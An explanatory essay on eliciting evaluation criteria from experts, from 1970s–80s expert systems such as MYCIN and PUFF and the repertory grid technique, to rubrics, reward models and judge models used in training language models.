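# Finding evaluation criteria by comparing examples, from expert systems to AI rewards

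## Why getting standards out of experts became a problem

Criteria elicitation means getting a person who judges well to state the standards they use. An experienced editor can often tell a good article from a poor one within minutes but still struggle to explain how. One way around this is to show the person a few examples side by side, ask how they differ, and use the answers as criteria. In the 1980s, builders of computer programs for medicine and industry did this with the repertory grid, an interview technique from the psychologist George Kelly's 1955 work. Developers of language models now do something similar to get criteria for training other models, though a language model often does the comparing. In both cases a machine has to apply the criteria, so they must be stated in fairly exact words.

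### Expert systems and knowledge engineers

An expert system is a program that uses a large store of specialists' knowledge to solve problems in one narrow field. MYCIN, which a Stanford group developed in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections, mainly of the blood, and on which antibiotics to give. Physicians often have to choose a treatment before a laboratory has positively identified the organism, which takes a day or two and sometimes longer. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, describe MYCIN's knowledge as about 200 rules, each with a premise and a conclusion.

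One of the rules is about bacteroides, a group of gut bacteria. If the patient has a primary bacteremia (a bacterial infection of the blood), the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably got in through the gastrointestinal tract, MYCIN identifies the organism as bacteroides with a certainty of .7. This number, called a "certainty factor", gives the strength of the evidence on a scale where 1 is certain. It is related to a probability but isn't one. MYCIN tallies the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then combines the two.

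To identify an organism, the program works backwards from the rules that could settle its identity, checking each rule's conditions against what the physician has typed in or by applying further rules. In Davis and colleagues' sample consultation, the patient is a 55-year-old man with a primary bacteremia. The culture came from his blood, and the physician enters the gastrointestinal tract as the suspected point of entry, adding a 6 to show some doubt. Those answers fit the three conditions, and MYCIN lists *Bacteroides fragilis* among six possible causes and recommends clindamycin for it.

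Shaw and Gaines, in *Expertise and expert systems*, call applying such rules "fairly simple data processing". Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, went further, arguing that the problem-solving power of these programs came mainly from the specialist's knowledge and only secondarily from the inference method. Building a useful program therefore depended mostly on getting the rules from specialists.

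Getting standards out of experts was the job of the knowledge engineer, who questioned an expert and turned the answers into a form a program could use. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes the routine. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer makes the changes and reruns old cases to see whether anything has broken, and the two discuss any problems. Then the expert tries new cases until something goes wrong, and they start again.

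The chapter also prints a transcript from 1974 in which a user enters another rule about bacteroides. The user types four conditions in plain English: the organism is a gram-negative rod, it is anaerobic, it came from the blood, and it probably entered through the gut. MYCIN prompts for a certainty from 1 to 10, and the user types 9. The program then prints the rule back, with the first condition split into one about staining (gram-negative) and one about shape (rod), and waits for the user to confirm it.

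Typing in the rule was easy, but choosing the 9 was harder. MYCIN's developers had assumed that an expert could write each rule without looking at the others. Some experts turned out to need to see similar rules, largely because they found it hard to put a number on a new rule in isolation. They could more readily judge that a piece of evidence was stronger than one example and weaker than another. The developers also had to give up their hope that experts could ignore how the program combined its rules, because an expert sometimes needs to know what a rule will do before writing it.

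### The bottleneck

The difficulty of getting an expert's knowledge into an expert system is usually called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Sources credit Feigenbaum with the name but disagree on the date. Shaw and Gaines cite a 1980 report, while Nicholson (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, traces the phrase "critical bottleneck" to 1977. In his 1977 memo, Feigenbaum calls the acquisition of domain knowledge "the bottleneck problem", so the earlier date is right for the idea and for the word "bottleneck".

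*Knowledge Engineering* traces the problem to DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. In its earliest version, the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code, and programmers had to rewrite that code for every new element or isotope. Storing facts separately from the code fixed this, but it did not help in the harder case, where nobody had ever written the facts down.

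Feigenbaum thought this was normal for experts. He argued that much of an expert's knowledge is private, "not because he is unwilling to share publicly how he performs", but because he is unable to. Almost everyone still began with the obvious method, asking the expert directly, and ran into several problems.

One problem was vocabulary. The knowledge engineer knows far less about the field than the expert, so the expert speaks to the engineer as if to a beginner. *Knowledge Engineering* warns that the words an expert uses with a novice are probably inadequate for solving hard problems. The two therefore had to build a working language before they could write useful rules. Shaw and Gaines add that an expert's own terms may be highly idiosyncratic.

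Another problem was that an interview recovers only what a person can put into words. In *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt describes experts whose knowledge has become so routine that they say some version of "I don't know how I do that". Experts who do have an answer are worse for the engineer. Shadbolt says it is common for an expert to give a perfectly valid decision and then a spurious account of how they reached it, so an engineer who writes that account down as a rule records one that nobody uses.

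System builders made this worse by being too trusting. *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods then in use, found that builders often tended to overvalue textbooks and experts' own claims about how they solve problems.

Shadbolt prints part of an interview with a geologist that shows what a well-run session could produce. The interviewer keeps to a short list of set questions, each with a purpose. "Why would you do that?", for example, turns an assertion into a rule. The geologist's answers yield two rules: large grains mean a plutonic rock, one that cooled slowly deep underground, and a pale rock has a high quartz content. Shadbolt rightly calls the dialogue rich, but both rules are also taught in any introductory geology course, and the interview alone doesn't show whether an experienced geologist with a rock in hand uses them or something else.

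Nicholson attributes the bottleneck to three features of knowledge acquisition: it comes early, so everything else waits for it; a useful system needs a lot of knowledge; and the process is slow. Feigenbaum describes a faster case, PUFF, a program that interpreted lung-function tests at a San Francisco hospital. Its builders needed less than 50 hours with their expert, and under 20 person-weeks of their own time, to produce 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. On 150 fresh cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the expert's between about 90% and 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the builders required the severity to match.

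*The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* describes an even quicker example. Expertech, a firm that sold expert-system software, got 18 general practitioners to spend a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine conditions, and by the end they could agree on draft knowledge bases. The commentary takes this as a sign that elicitation "need not be a serious problem" if the experts are motivated. The evidence for that seems weak, since the commentary also describes the experiment as ad hoc and the drafts as "far from complete".

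PUFF is the better evidence. Its builders worked through 100 cases, chosen to span the range of lung disease, rather than relying on the physiologist to state general principles. They added rules as these emerged and ran more cases to expose the gaps. Feigenbaum likewise advised that private knowledge comes out through painstaking work on many highly specific problems. The MYCIN group's TEIRESIAS program took an expert back through a diagnosis the expert disagreed with to find the faulty rule. The group similarly concluded that a specific case was an effective way to focus the expert's attention, although its infectious-disease specialists never used the whole program routinely.

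Feigenbaum's remark about the bottleneck comes in a passage about leaving the expert out. Meta-DENDRAL was a program that generated rules to account for measurements from molecules of known structure. It reproduced some of the rules chemists had earlier supplied by hand and found others they had not worked out. Chemistry suited this approach because the program could test a candidate rule against the known structures, but there is no such measurement for the quality of an essay.

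### How a reward trains a language model

Training language models by reward brought the old problem back in a different way. A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, by assigning a probability to each possible continuation and drawing one at random. The developer gives the model a prompt and lets it generate several answers, which differ because of the random draws. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the better-scoring answers more probable and the worse-scoring ones less probable. A common scheme compares each score with the average. If four answers score 2, 5, 5 and 8, the average is 5, so the scheme makes the answer with the 8 more probable and the one with the 2 less probable, and leaves the other two about where they were. Developers repeat this over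 a great many prompts. The model being trained is called the policy model.

A program can score an AI's answer to a sum by comparing it with the correct one, or its computer code by running tests. There is no answer key for a condolence letter, a legal memo or advice to a worried patient, so developers have had to rely on judgement to score these.

The simplest record of a judgement is a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which of them somebody preferred. With enough pairs a developer can train a separate model, a reward model, to give any answer a score *r*. The usual method picks the scores so that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

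1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

The probability that A is preferred is 50% when A and B have equal scores and about 73% when A scores one point higher. The reward model can then supply the score needed for training without anyone having to explain their preferences.

Preference pairs are attractive because experts don't have to explain their choices, but the labels therefore record which answer won without recording why. If physicians prefer the more careful of two answers, and the careful answers also happen to be longer, the pairs support a reward for length as well as they support a reward for care. The developer can't tell which one the reward model contains by inspecting it. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the website of Tom Gruber, a computer scientist who worked on the knowledge acquisition bottleneck in the 1980s, makes the same criticism of machine learning in general. It says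 that machine learning builds models from examples of people solving problems, without their justifications, and that the resulting models are largely black boxes.

Developers can also have a language model, called a judge model, score or compare answers. If the judge model is told only to pick the better answer, it uses a standard that the developer has not chosen and can't see. A rubric makes the standard explicit by listing criteria, often weighted, that the judge model checks one at a time. For example, a rubric for answers to patients might give 5 points for stating when to seek emergency care, 3 for mentioning a relevant drug interaction and 2 for avoiding jargon. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria gets 7 out of 10, and a physician who disagrees with that score can point to the criterion that produced it.

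Even when work has no answer key, a reward model can score it without stated criteria, but people then can't see, dispute or correct what is being rewarded. To make that possible, someone has to put the judgement into words that a machine can apply, which was the knowledge engineer's job.

### Three questions about a criterion

A list of criteria raises three separate questions, whether it comes from an interview in 1980 or from a language model. Does the expert use each criterion? Is the list complete? Can the machine apply it? A yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to another, and much of the evidence on elicitation bears on only one of them.

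PUFF's 55 rules, taken together, gave nearly the same diagnoses as the physiologist. This does not show that the physiologist thinks in those rules, because a different set could have led to the same diagnoses on the same 150 cases. The difference hardly matters to a hospital that wants its lung tests read, until it sees cases unlike those in the test. Two sets of rules that agree on familiar cases may disagree on new ones. The same limitation applies to a rubric that reproduces a physician's preferences.

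It is harder to tell whether criteria are complete, because a missing criterion goes unnoticed until a case requires it. Expertech's general practitioners could agree on everything they had written and still have left out most of what they knew. In an expert system, a missing criterion leads to a wrong diagnosis or none, and PUFF's expert was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated when this happened. The omission is harder to notice in reward training. The policy model gets no reward for a quality that is missing from the rubric, so it isn't trained towards that quality, however much the expert cares about it.

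The older systems had strict checks on whether the machine could apply a criterion. Every condition in a MYCIN rule had to fit one of 24 standard functions, and EMYCIN, a general-purpose version of the program without the medical knowledge, checked each new rule for undefined terms and prompted the author to define them. A judge model has no such check. It will score an answer on "shows good clinical judgement" without a definition of the phrase, and a different judge model may well return a different score. Some criteria are valid but depend on information the machine can't observe. Physicians go partly by how ill a patient looks, which MYCIN couldn't see, so it asked the physician to rate the patient's degree of sickness from 0 to 4. A judge model that is given only a written answer has no physician to supply that rating.

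## How a repertory grid interview works

In a repertory grid interview, the expert says how the examples differ, and the interviewer writes down each difference as a pair of contrasting descriptions. The expert then rates every example on every pair, which produces a table of numbers. George Kelly, an American clinical psychologist, designed the procedure for therapy, where the examples were usually people in the client's life. It works much the same way when the examples are essays, rock samples or reports.

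### Kelly's theory

Kelly thought that people are always trying to anticipate what will happen next, using distinctions drawn from earlier experience. He called these distinctions constructs. Each has two contrasting poles, such as "clear – muddled". *On Becoming A Personal Scientist* (Shaw, 1980) retells Kelly's account of afternoons spent alternating between research students and therapy clients. It took him a long time to notice that he was doing the same sort of thing with both. His theory treats everybody as a kind of scientist, who forms hypotheses about the world and revises them when events contradict them.

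The pole that a person leaves unsaid is part of what the construct means. In Shaw's collection *Recent Advances in Personal Construct Technology* (1981), Jack Adams-Webber, who trained under Kelly, recalls the advice that a therapist should listen for the contrast a client has in mind. A client who says that all people are basically good may once have believed the reverse, or may have cynical parents. Standards of quality also depend on the intended contrast. An editor who praises a report as "clear" might mean that it isn't muddled or that it isn't technical, and those standards would favour different reports.

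Kelly also held that each construct has a limited range of convenience, the set of things to which it can sensibly apply. Black versus white can apply to shoes, for example, but not to the time of day. He regarded constructs as interpretations that people can revise or replace. He called this position "constructive alternativism", according to Zuber-Skerritt, who writes about grids in higher education. An interviewer who accepts this position looks for the description the expert uses, which may differ from a textbook's. Whether the expert used that description before being asked is a separate problem. EduTechWiki's *Repertory grid technique* traces the word "repertory" to "repertoire", the stock of constructs a person has built up.

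### Comparing three examples

Grid users call the examples elements. Kelly gave his clients a list of roles, such as mother, boss and rejected teacher, and asked them to name a real person for each. In a guide for industrial users in Shaw's collection, Mark Easterby-Smith gives rules for choosing elements on other subjects. The elements should all be of one kind, such as people or activities, because "honest – dishonest" fits most colleagues but doesn't fit "attending meetings". They should include both good and bad cases. The expert should know each one first-hand, since a trainee who has never chaired a meeting can't say much about chairing one. Kelly's grids often had 15 to 25 elements, but Easterby-Smith thinks that a dozen is plenty for most industrial purposes and that fewer than six or seven can distort a computer analysis.

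The interviewer then picks three elements, called a triad, and asks how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Three is the smallest number that can show a likeness and a difference at once. Shaw illustrates the question with five people's answers about mathematics, English literature and art:

| Person | The two alike | What they share | The odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janet | Mathematics, literature | A body of knowledge | Art: self-expression |
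| Mary | Mathematics, literature | Useful in life | Art: a waste of time |
| John | Mathematics, art | Communication by symbols and forms | Literature: communication by words |
| Lynn | Mathematics, art | Fun and easy | Literature: writing essays, which she dislikes |
| Philip | Literature, art | About life | Mathematics: abstract |

Janet and Mary grouped the same two subjects together for unrelated reasons, and so did John and Lynn. If the interviewer had recorded only the groupings, Janet and Mary would have seemed to agree. Preference pairs also record a choice without the reason for it, but the triad question asks the person to give the reason.

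The interviewer then presents other triads, and each one usually yields a new construct. Easterby-Smith advises against keeping two of the same elements in consecutive triads, because people then struggle to think of anything new to say. He also recommends using every element about equally often, so that a few don't determine most of the constructs.

Some interviewers instead show two elements and ask whether they are alike or different, and in what way. This is easier for the expert and helps when each element is complicated, such as a relationship between two people. The drawback, according to Easterby-Smith, is that the answers tend to be a word and its plain negative. In a card sort, the expert gets the full set at once, with one card for each element. The expert sorts the cards into piles of similar items, says what each pile has in common, and then sorts them all again on some other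 basis. Card sorts can also be done without words, because the interviewer can just record which cards went together. Researchers have used them with children and with patients who could not speak, and Easterby-Smith suggests them for art objects and for manufactured goods under inspection. A wordless sort shows that an inspector can tell two kinds of fabric apart, but it doesn't give a criterion that anyone else could apply.

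### Asking for the contrast

After the expert has said how two elements are alike, the interviewer still needs the other pole. The two standard ways to ask for it are "How does the third one differ?" and "What would be the opposite of that?", and they often get different answers.

Suppose an editor compares three reports and says that two of them admit what the evidence cannot show. If the interviewer asks for the opposite, the editor may say "doesn't admit it". That is a poor contrast because it also covers a report with nothing to admit. If the interviewer instead asks how the third report differs, the editor may say that it hides the gaps in its evidence, which is much more informative. But the editor may also say that the third report is eighty pages long, which is true and may matter but has nothing to do with candour.

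Specialists disagree about which question is better. Shaw reports that Epting, Suchman and Nickeson found in 1971 that asking for the opposite produced a greater number of differentiated constructs. Easterby-Smith warns that asking for opposites produces logical opposites instead of the contrast a person has in mind. In his example, the logical opposite of "ambitious" is "not ambitious", but a manager may be contrasting ambitious people with those who don't trample on their colleagues. Resnick and Landfield had already called constructs "peculiar" in 1961 if their poles were not ordinary opposites. Easterby-Smith gives an example but no measurements, so Epting and colleagues have the better evidence on how many constructs each question yields. Their count doesn't show which question gets closer to the expert's meaning.

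The eighty-page answer has a problem too, because its two poles belong to different scales. Shaw gives the example "long – green". Somebody may well have separated three objects that way, but nobody can place a short red object on the resulting scale. She suggests that the interviewer might encourage the person to split it into "long – short" and "red – green". This matters if someone else will use the construct as a criterion. If a scale ran from "admits the gaps" to "eighty pages long", a judge model would have no sensible score for a short report that hides its gaps. It could score that report on a scale from "admits the gaps" to "hides the gaps". It seems safest to ask how the third element differs and then check that the two poles belong to one scale. Shaw sometimes switched between the questions to suit the person.

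Some answers need a follow-up question however the interviewer words the first one. "Is OK – not so good" adds little to a grid. "Lives in Brighton" is useful only if the expert can infer something about the person from it, so Easterby-Smith would ask what effect living there has.

### Rating every element

The expert then rates all the elements on the new construct, including those that weren't in the triad. A five-point scale is common, with 1 for the left-hand pole and 5 for the right-hand one. Rating the elements often changes the construct.

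Shaw and Gaines (1987), in *KITTEN*, give an example from a program that conducts the interview on a screen. A user called Bill is thinking about which managers are effective. From the triad CN, MT and CY, he picks out CY as different because CN and MT are intelligent and CY is dim. Then he places the other managers on the scale and revises his first ratings. He moves CY up to the middle because a manager called CSH is dimmer, and he moves MT below CY, near the bottom. If the interview had stopped at the triad, it would have recorded MT as intelligent.

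The ratings also show what the expert means by a label, which may differ from its usual meaning. When Shaw and Gaines rated some books on artificial intelligence on "multi-authored – single-authored", they put a book by Winston and Horn at the single-authored end because they regarded it as one concerted effort, even though it has two authors. They argue that a label need not have a publicly agreed meaning, since it is only a memory aid for the person who produced it. Private meanings are reasonable in therapy, but they are a serious limitation if somebody else has to use the label as a criterion, because a judge model that read "single-authored" would count the names on the cover.

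A rating of 3 is especially hard to interpret. In their chapter of Shaw's collection, Gaines and Shaw list several possible meanings: the element lies halfway between the poles, it belongs to both, it belongs to neither, it belongs sometimes to one and sometimes to the other, or the person is unsure. Shaw's 1980 programs made this worse by requiring a 3 whenever a construct didn't apply to an element, so an element outside the range of convenience looked the same as an average one. The psychologist Landfield addressed this by allowing separate marks for "neither pole applies" and "either pole applies".

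Some interviewers have the expert rank the elements instead of rating them. Ranking forces the expert to make distinctions they may not see, and Easterby-Smith thinks it also makes people more likely to focus on one pole and forget the other. That is a problem because the order can depend on the other pole. In an example Shaw quotes, a man may rank his girlfriend as more "cool" than her mother if the contrast is "uncool", but as less "cool" if the contrast is "warm". According to Shaw, about 70% of grid studies used ratings.

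The interviewer then repeats the cycle of triad, contrast and ratings. The George Kelly Society describes using many triads to get a broad sample of a person's constructs. Easterby-Smith would stop at about eight constructs with busy managers, because a grid of ten elements and ten constructs can take two hours.

### Laddering

A construct describes a difference, but not which side is better or why the difference matters. Interviewers find this out by laddering, which means asking which pole the person prefers and then why. In Easterby-Smith's example, someone would rather be extrovert than introvert because people respect extroverts and disregard introverts. Asked why respect matters, the person says that it shows you are valuable, whereas people whom others disregard are worthless. Each "why" leads to a more general construct, in this case from extrovert versus introvert to valuable versus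 worthless.

Questions that begin with "what" or "how" lead the other way. If asked what "extrovert" means, the same person might say "keen to talk to strangers", as opposed to "avoids talking to strangers", which an observer could check. The invented editor could go up from "admits what the evidence cannot show" to "readers can trust it", or down to "has a sentence naming a question the data leave open". The higher criterion explains why the original one matters, but the lower one is easier for a machine to apply. The lower one is also easier to satisfy without being candid, because a report can include such a sentence and still obscure the most important gap in the evidence.

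### How closely two constructs match

Once the grid is finished, the interviewer can compare constructs by arithmetic. In the invented grid below, the editor has rated five reports on two constructs. A real grid would have more reports and more constructs.

| 1 means | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Report 5 | 5 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits what the evidence cannot show | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Hides it |
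| Reader could act on it | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Reader could not |
| *Difference* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |

The differences add up to 3. Two ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4, so five reports could have produced a total of 20. The match is the part of that total that the ratings did not use up, as a percentage:

match = 100 − 100 × *D* / (*e* × (*r* − 1))

Here *D* is the sum of the differences, *e* is the number of elements and *r* is the number of points on the scale. For the editor's grid, the formula gives 100 − 100 × 3 / (5 × 4), or 85%. Devi, a contributor to a mailing list about grids, posted this version in 1996 to correct an earlier message that had *r* in place of *r* − 1. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology calls a sum of differences like *D* a city-block distance.

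Shaw's 1980 book uses a different formula for constructs, with 200 in place of the first 100 after the minus sign, which gives the same grid a score of 70. The scores differ because Shaw's scale runs from 100 down to −100. A strongly negative score means that the two constructs would match well if the poles of one were swapped, which is useful because the choice of left pole is arbitrary. In one of her examples, "long – short" scores −25 against "red – green" but 50 against "green – red".

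Her program FOCUS uses these scores to rearrange the whole grid. It calculates the score for every pair of constructs, reversing constructs where that improves the match, and puts the best-matching ones next to each other. It then reorders the elements in the same way, but without reversing any. For example, if construct 1 matches construct 4 at 83% and construct 2 at 68%, and construct 3 matches construct 4 at 52%, the new order of constructs is 3, 4, 1, 2. The original ratings remain visible, so the expert can see what produced each cluster and dispute it. The Internet Encyclopaedia lists FOCUS in three later programs, including RepGrid, for which Gaines and Shaw were still writing instructions in 2021 (*RepGrid Manual*).

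An 85% match between two rows can arise by chance. If two people each filled in a row with random numbers from 1 to 5, their rows would match at 60% on average. With only five elements, about 8% of such pairs would match at 85% or better, either as rated or with one row's scale reversed. A grid with ten constructs has 45 pairs of rows, so three or four of them could be expected to match that well by chance.

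Bunched ratings can also raise the score. If someone rates five reports 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 on one construct and 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 on another, the match is 90%, although the two constructs single out different reports. The correlation between those rows, which measures whether ratings rise and fall together, is −0.25. For this sort of reason, Chris Evans, replying to Devi on the mailing list, argued that correlation suits constructs better and that matching scores suit elements. Devi conceded that Evans was probably right. But correlation ignores differences in level, so it treats 1, 2, 1, 2 and 4, 5, 4, 5 as a perfect fit even though the rows are at opposite poles. The choice hardly matters for the editor's grid, where the correlation is 0.91.

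Shaw tried several corrections for the way people bunch their ratings. For one pair of constructs, the corrected scores ranged from 6 to 38 on her scale. She concluded that no single method could be right for everybody and that the person should see the alternatives. A matching score is therefore better used to prompt further questions than to decide how closely two constructs match.

Even a match that isn't luck doesn't show that two constructs mean the same thing. The editor may believe that candid reports are more useful, or may happen to have compared two good reports with three bad ones. Or the editor may have liked Reports 1 and 2 and rated them higher on everything. The same doubt applies when interviewers match constructs against an overall verdict. Easterby-Smith describes a method of Honey's in which a sales trainee rates six salesmen on the trainee's own constructs and on "most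 effective – least effective". In the worked example, the ratings on one construct differ from the effectiveness ratings by a total of 4 points, and those on the others by 9 and 10. This shows which quality is most closely tied to the trainee's idea of effectiveness, but not whether the trainee judged that quality or effectiveness first.

### When one construct implies another

A match is the same in both directions, but many relations between qualities aren't. Gaines and Shaw give the example of "runs – doesn't run" and "energetic – passive". Everyone who runs is energetic, but many energetic people don't run. Their program ENTAIL searches for these one-way relations. In its simplest form, with each element at one pole or the other, "runs" entails "energetic" if every element at the "runs" pole is also at the "energetic" pole. One energetic person who doesn't run rules out the reverse entailment.

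Gaines and Shaw tried their test on a grid in which a woman called Jane had sorted twelve acquaintances on eight constructs. Everyone she placed at the pole that began "artistic" was also at the pole that began "creative". The reverse was not true, because acquaintance 10 was at the creative pole but not the artistic one. When Gaines and Shaw relaxed the test from "always" to "usually", which tolerates an exception or two, this difference disappeared and seven of the eight constructs merged into one, so the finer distinctions in her grid had depended on very few people.

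On a five-point scale, an element can belong to a pole to a greater or lesser degree, so an entailment can be more or less true. Shaw and Gaines (1986), in *Techniques for Knowledge Acquisition and Transfer*, give results for a grid of ten staff members. An entailment has a truth value of 1.00 if nobody belongs more to the first pole than to the second. Otherwise, it loses 0.20 for each point of the largest difference in that direction. "Self starters" entails "overall rating high" with a truth value of 1.00, but the reverse has only 0.60, because one person with a middling overall rating of 3 got a 5, the worst mark, for needing a push. The two constructs match at about 83%, but that figure doesn't show the direction of the entailment. The program can also turn such entailments into rules for an expert system.

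On the editor's five reports, the same arithmetic gives 0.80 in both directions. Suppose the editor adds a sixth report that hides its gaps completely (5) but makes a recommendation any reader could act on (1). "Admits what the evidence cannot show" still entails "reader could act on it" at 0.80. The reverse drops to 0.20, if each further point of shortfall lowers the score by the same amount, and the match falls from 85% to 71%, so one more example was enough to show that a report can be useful without being candid.

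ENTAIL can't distinguish a real regularity from one that appears only because the grid lacks a counterexample. Gaines and Shaw say that two constructs should be called equivalent only "in relation to" the elements in the grid, and that extending the claim to anything else is a guess. The first version of the program listed every entailment that the grid did not contradict and left the expert to remove the silly ones. A later version also ranks the entailments by an estimate of how much each reduces uncertainty about the ratings. This removes many trivial results, but it doesn't fill gaps in the examples.

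When two of Bill's constructs matched closely, the KITTEN program asked him to think of a manager who would fall at opposite ends of them, and he added NTM. When two managers matched closely, it asked for a construct that would separate them. Bill named one, but then moved one of the managers back towards the other because he could not easily tell them apart. He ignored an early entailment from "dim" to "unwilling" because he had rated too few managers on too few constructs for it to mean much.

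## How grids became expert systems

The repertory grid interview suited automation because it follows a fixed routine and ends in arithmetic. In 1980 Brian Gaines and Mildred Shaw, later of the University of Calgary, proposed basing expert systems on Kelly's psychology and described programs that extracted rules from grids. John Boose, at Boeing Computer Services in Seattle, then wrote the Expertise Transfer System (ETS), which interviewed experts on screen and turned the finished grids into rules.

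Both groups wanted experts to work without a knowledge engineer. In their paper on the KITTEN program, Shaw and Gaines argued that computers and software were getting cheaper, which left the engineer's time as the main expense. They also thought that knowledge might get lost when it passed through the engineer, and that an expert's ignorance of programming might do less harm than an engineer's ignorance of the field. That is plausible, given the trouble engineers had with experts' vocabulary. But a human interviewer can notice a useless answer, such as "lives in Brighton", and ask what it implies, while a program does this only if somebody has built the question in.

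### From a grid to a consultation

*Personal Construct Theory and the Transfer of Human Expertise* (Boose, 1984) presented ETS as an adaptation of methods from psychotherapy. ETS wrote rules for existing expert-system software, including an extended version of EMYCIN. In an invented example, a travel adviser in London wants a program that recommends winter destinations. The adviser begins by listing the possible answers, which are the elements of the grid: Paris, Oslo, Bangkok and Sydney.

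The program shows the adviser Paris, Oslo and Sydney and prompts them to say how two of the cities are alike but different from the third. The adviser answers that Paris and Oslo are near and Sydney is far, and calls this trait DISTANCE. The adviser names two more traits by comparing other groups of three cities, and rates every city on all three traits.

| 1 means | Paris | Oslo | Bangkok | Sydney | 5 means |
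|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Far |
| Warm in January | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Cold in January |
| Cheap once there | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Expensive once there |

Next, the program looks for implications and shows them to the adviser for review. In this grid the near cities are cold in January, so the program proposes that "near" implies "cold in January". The adviser objects that Tenerife is fairly near and warm, and adds it to the grid. If the adviser had accepted the implication, it would have become a rule linking one trait to another.

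The program also makes rules from the individual ratings. Paris has a 1 for DISTANCE, so one rule is that if the traveller wants somewhere near, the answer is Paris. Oslo's 2 produces a similar but weaker rule, and Sydney's 5 produces a rule for travellers who want to go far. Each rule has a certainty factor, as in MYCIN.

In a consultation, the program asks a traveller which traits they want, combines the support for each city and returns a ranked list. Someone who wants a near, warm place should now get Tenerife. If the adviser hadn't objected, the program would have ranked four cities, none of them both near and warm. The adviser can test the system on travellers they know and change the grid when the ranking looks wrong.

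Boose's 1986 book, *Expertise transfer for expert system design*, says readers can carry out the basic procedures with paper and pencil. The computer mainly made them faster. Experts typically produced grids from six by six to ten by ten in about half an hour, and a prototype took an hour or less, compared with the two hours Boose gave in 1984. By the end of that year, there were hundreds of prototypes.

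Half an hour is very fast. Easterby-Smith allowed up to two hours for a ten-by-ten grid with a human interviewer. Such a grid has 100 ratings, so half an hour leaves 18 seconds for each, even if the expert spends no time thinking of constructs.

The builders of ETS admitted that they had not formally studied it. The number of prototypes is good evidence that experts could use the program, but not that its advice was right. Shaw and Gaines mention reported successes at Boeing and Lockheed, as well as a validation study in statistics. But in 1989 Boose and Gaines, who had founded the field's main workshop series, still listed the lack of variety, detail and evaluation in case histories as a major obstacle to applying these techniques.

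### The Calgary programs

Shaw's PLANET, a set of programs for eliciting and analysing grids, had users in clinical psychology, education and management before she and Gaines applied it to expert systems. KITTEN, which they described in 1987, added tools for tasks that are hard to do with a grid, including choosing the elements. A program called TEXAN indexed a manual or textbook, found words that tended to occur close together and offered the clusters to the expert as possible starting points. Another program, ATOM, derived rules from a record of what the expert did. Shaw and Gaines justified ATOM by citing Michalski and Chilausky, who had shown in 1980 that rules derived from an expert's behaviour could work where rules from interviews were clearly inadequate.

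KITTEN could also turn a grid into rules for an expert system. Shaw and Gaines did this with the grid of ten staff members described earlier, using the overall rating as the conclusion and the other constructs as possible evidence. ENTAIL printed 43 entailments that passed its cutoff, such as that reliable people got a high overall rating and that people who needed supervision got a low one. Shaw and Gaines loaded these rules into Nexpert, a commercial expert-system program. Nexpert displayed questions such as whether there was evidence that the person was reliable, and the user could answer true, false or not known, or ask why the question was needed.

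The expert was supposed to try out cases in Nexpert and remove any rules that seemed spurious. The list needed checking. One of the 43 entailments was that "old sweats" (long-serving staff) implied "dim", with a truth value of 0.80. Two others were that "dim" implied "not so reliable" (0.60) and that "not so reliable" implied "overall rating low" (0.80). A program that chained the three could give people a low rating because of their long service.

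The grid contradicts that conclusion. One employee has a 4 on the scale from "new boy" to "old sweats" but the best possible mark for both reliability and overall rating. Each link in the chain allows a small mismatch, and for this employee the mismatches add up. Applying the same arithmetic directly to "old sweats" and "overall rating low" gives a truth value of only 0.40, and the entailment doesn't appear on the list. An expert who reviewed the rules one at a time could easily miss the fault, because it comes from combining them. Testing whole cases is a better check, provided that the cases include a capable employee with long service.

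### What the interview contributed

Builders who wanted a quick prototype still used triads instead of letting experts type in whatever traits came to mind. *Beyond the Repertory Grid* (Bradshaw, Ford and colleagues, 1993) explains that experts are good at listing terms for their field, but the terms they list freely tend to describe the elements without helping to tell them apart. With a triad, the expert only has to state a distinction. In one project, a physician explaining how to diagnose abnormal movement of the heart wall did not mention the most important sign, which he called a "blue finger", until he had completed a grid.

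This result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert, and it is unknown whether a longer conversation would have brought out the same sign. Bradshaw and colleagues also report, from practical experience rather than measurements, that distinctions drawn between only two elements were more specific to those two and less likely to apply to elements added later. This matters for preference pairs, which contain only two answers.

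### The limits the builders listed

ETS worked only for what Boose called analysis problems, whose solutions the expert could list in advance. These include diagnosis and classification, where the expert picks from known possibilities, but not design or planning, where the answer has to be put together from parts. For example, a travel adviser can list cities, but there are too many possible three-week itineraries to list.

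This limit only partly applies to criteria for judging written answers. Nobody can list all the possible answers to a patient's question, so a rule that ends in one particular answer would be useless. But the constructs can still apply to an answer that nobody has seen before, and a judge model only has to assess an answer that already exists. The policy model has to write that answer, and a grid is little help with that.

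A grid also holds little causal or procedural knowledge. The physician's grid records that the blue finger goes with ischemia (a restricted blood supply) and is absent in cardiomyopathy (a disease of the heart muscle), but not why. It also doesn't show which test to do first, or when a result makes the next test unnecessary. A physician may need exactly this knowledge when a case doesn't fit the usual pattern.

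Size was a more practical problem. One grid reached 38 by 35, which the builders found unwieldy. Its 1,330 cells would take more than six and a half hours to rate at 18 seconds each, and there would also be at least 595 pairs of constructs to compare.

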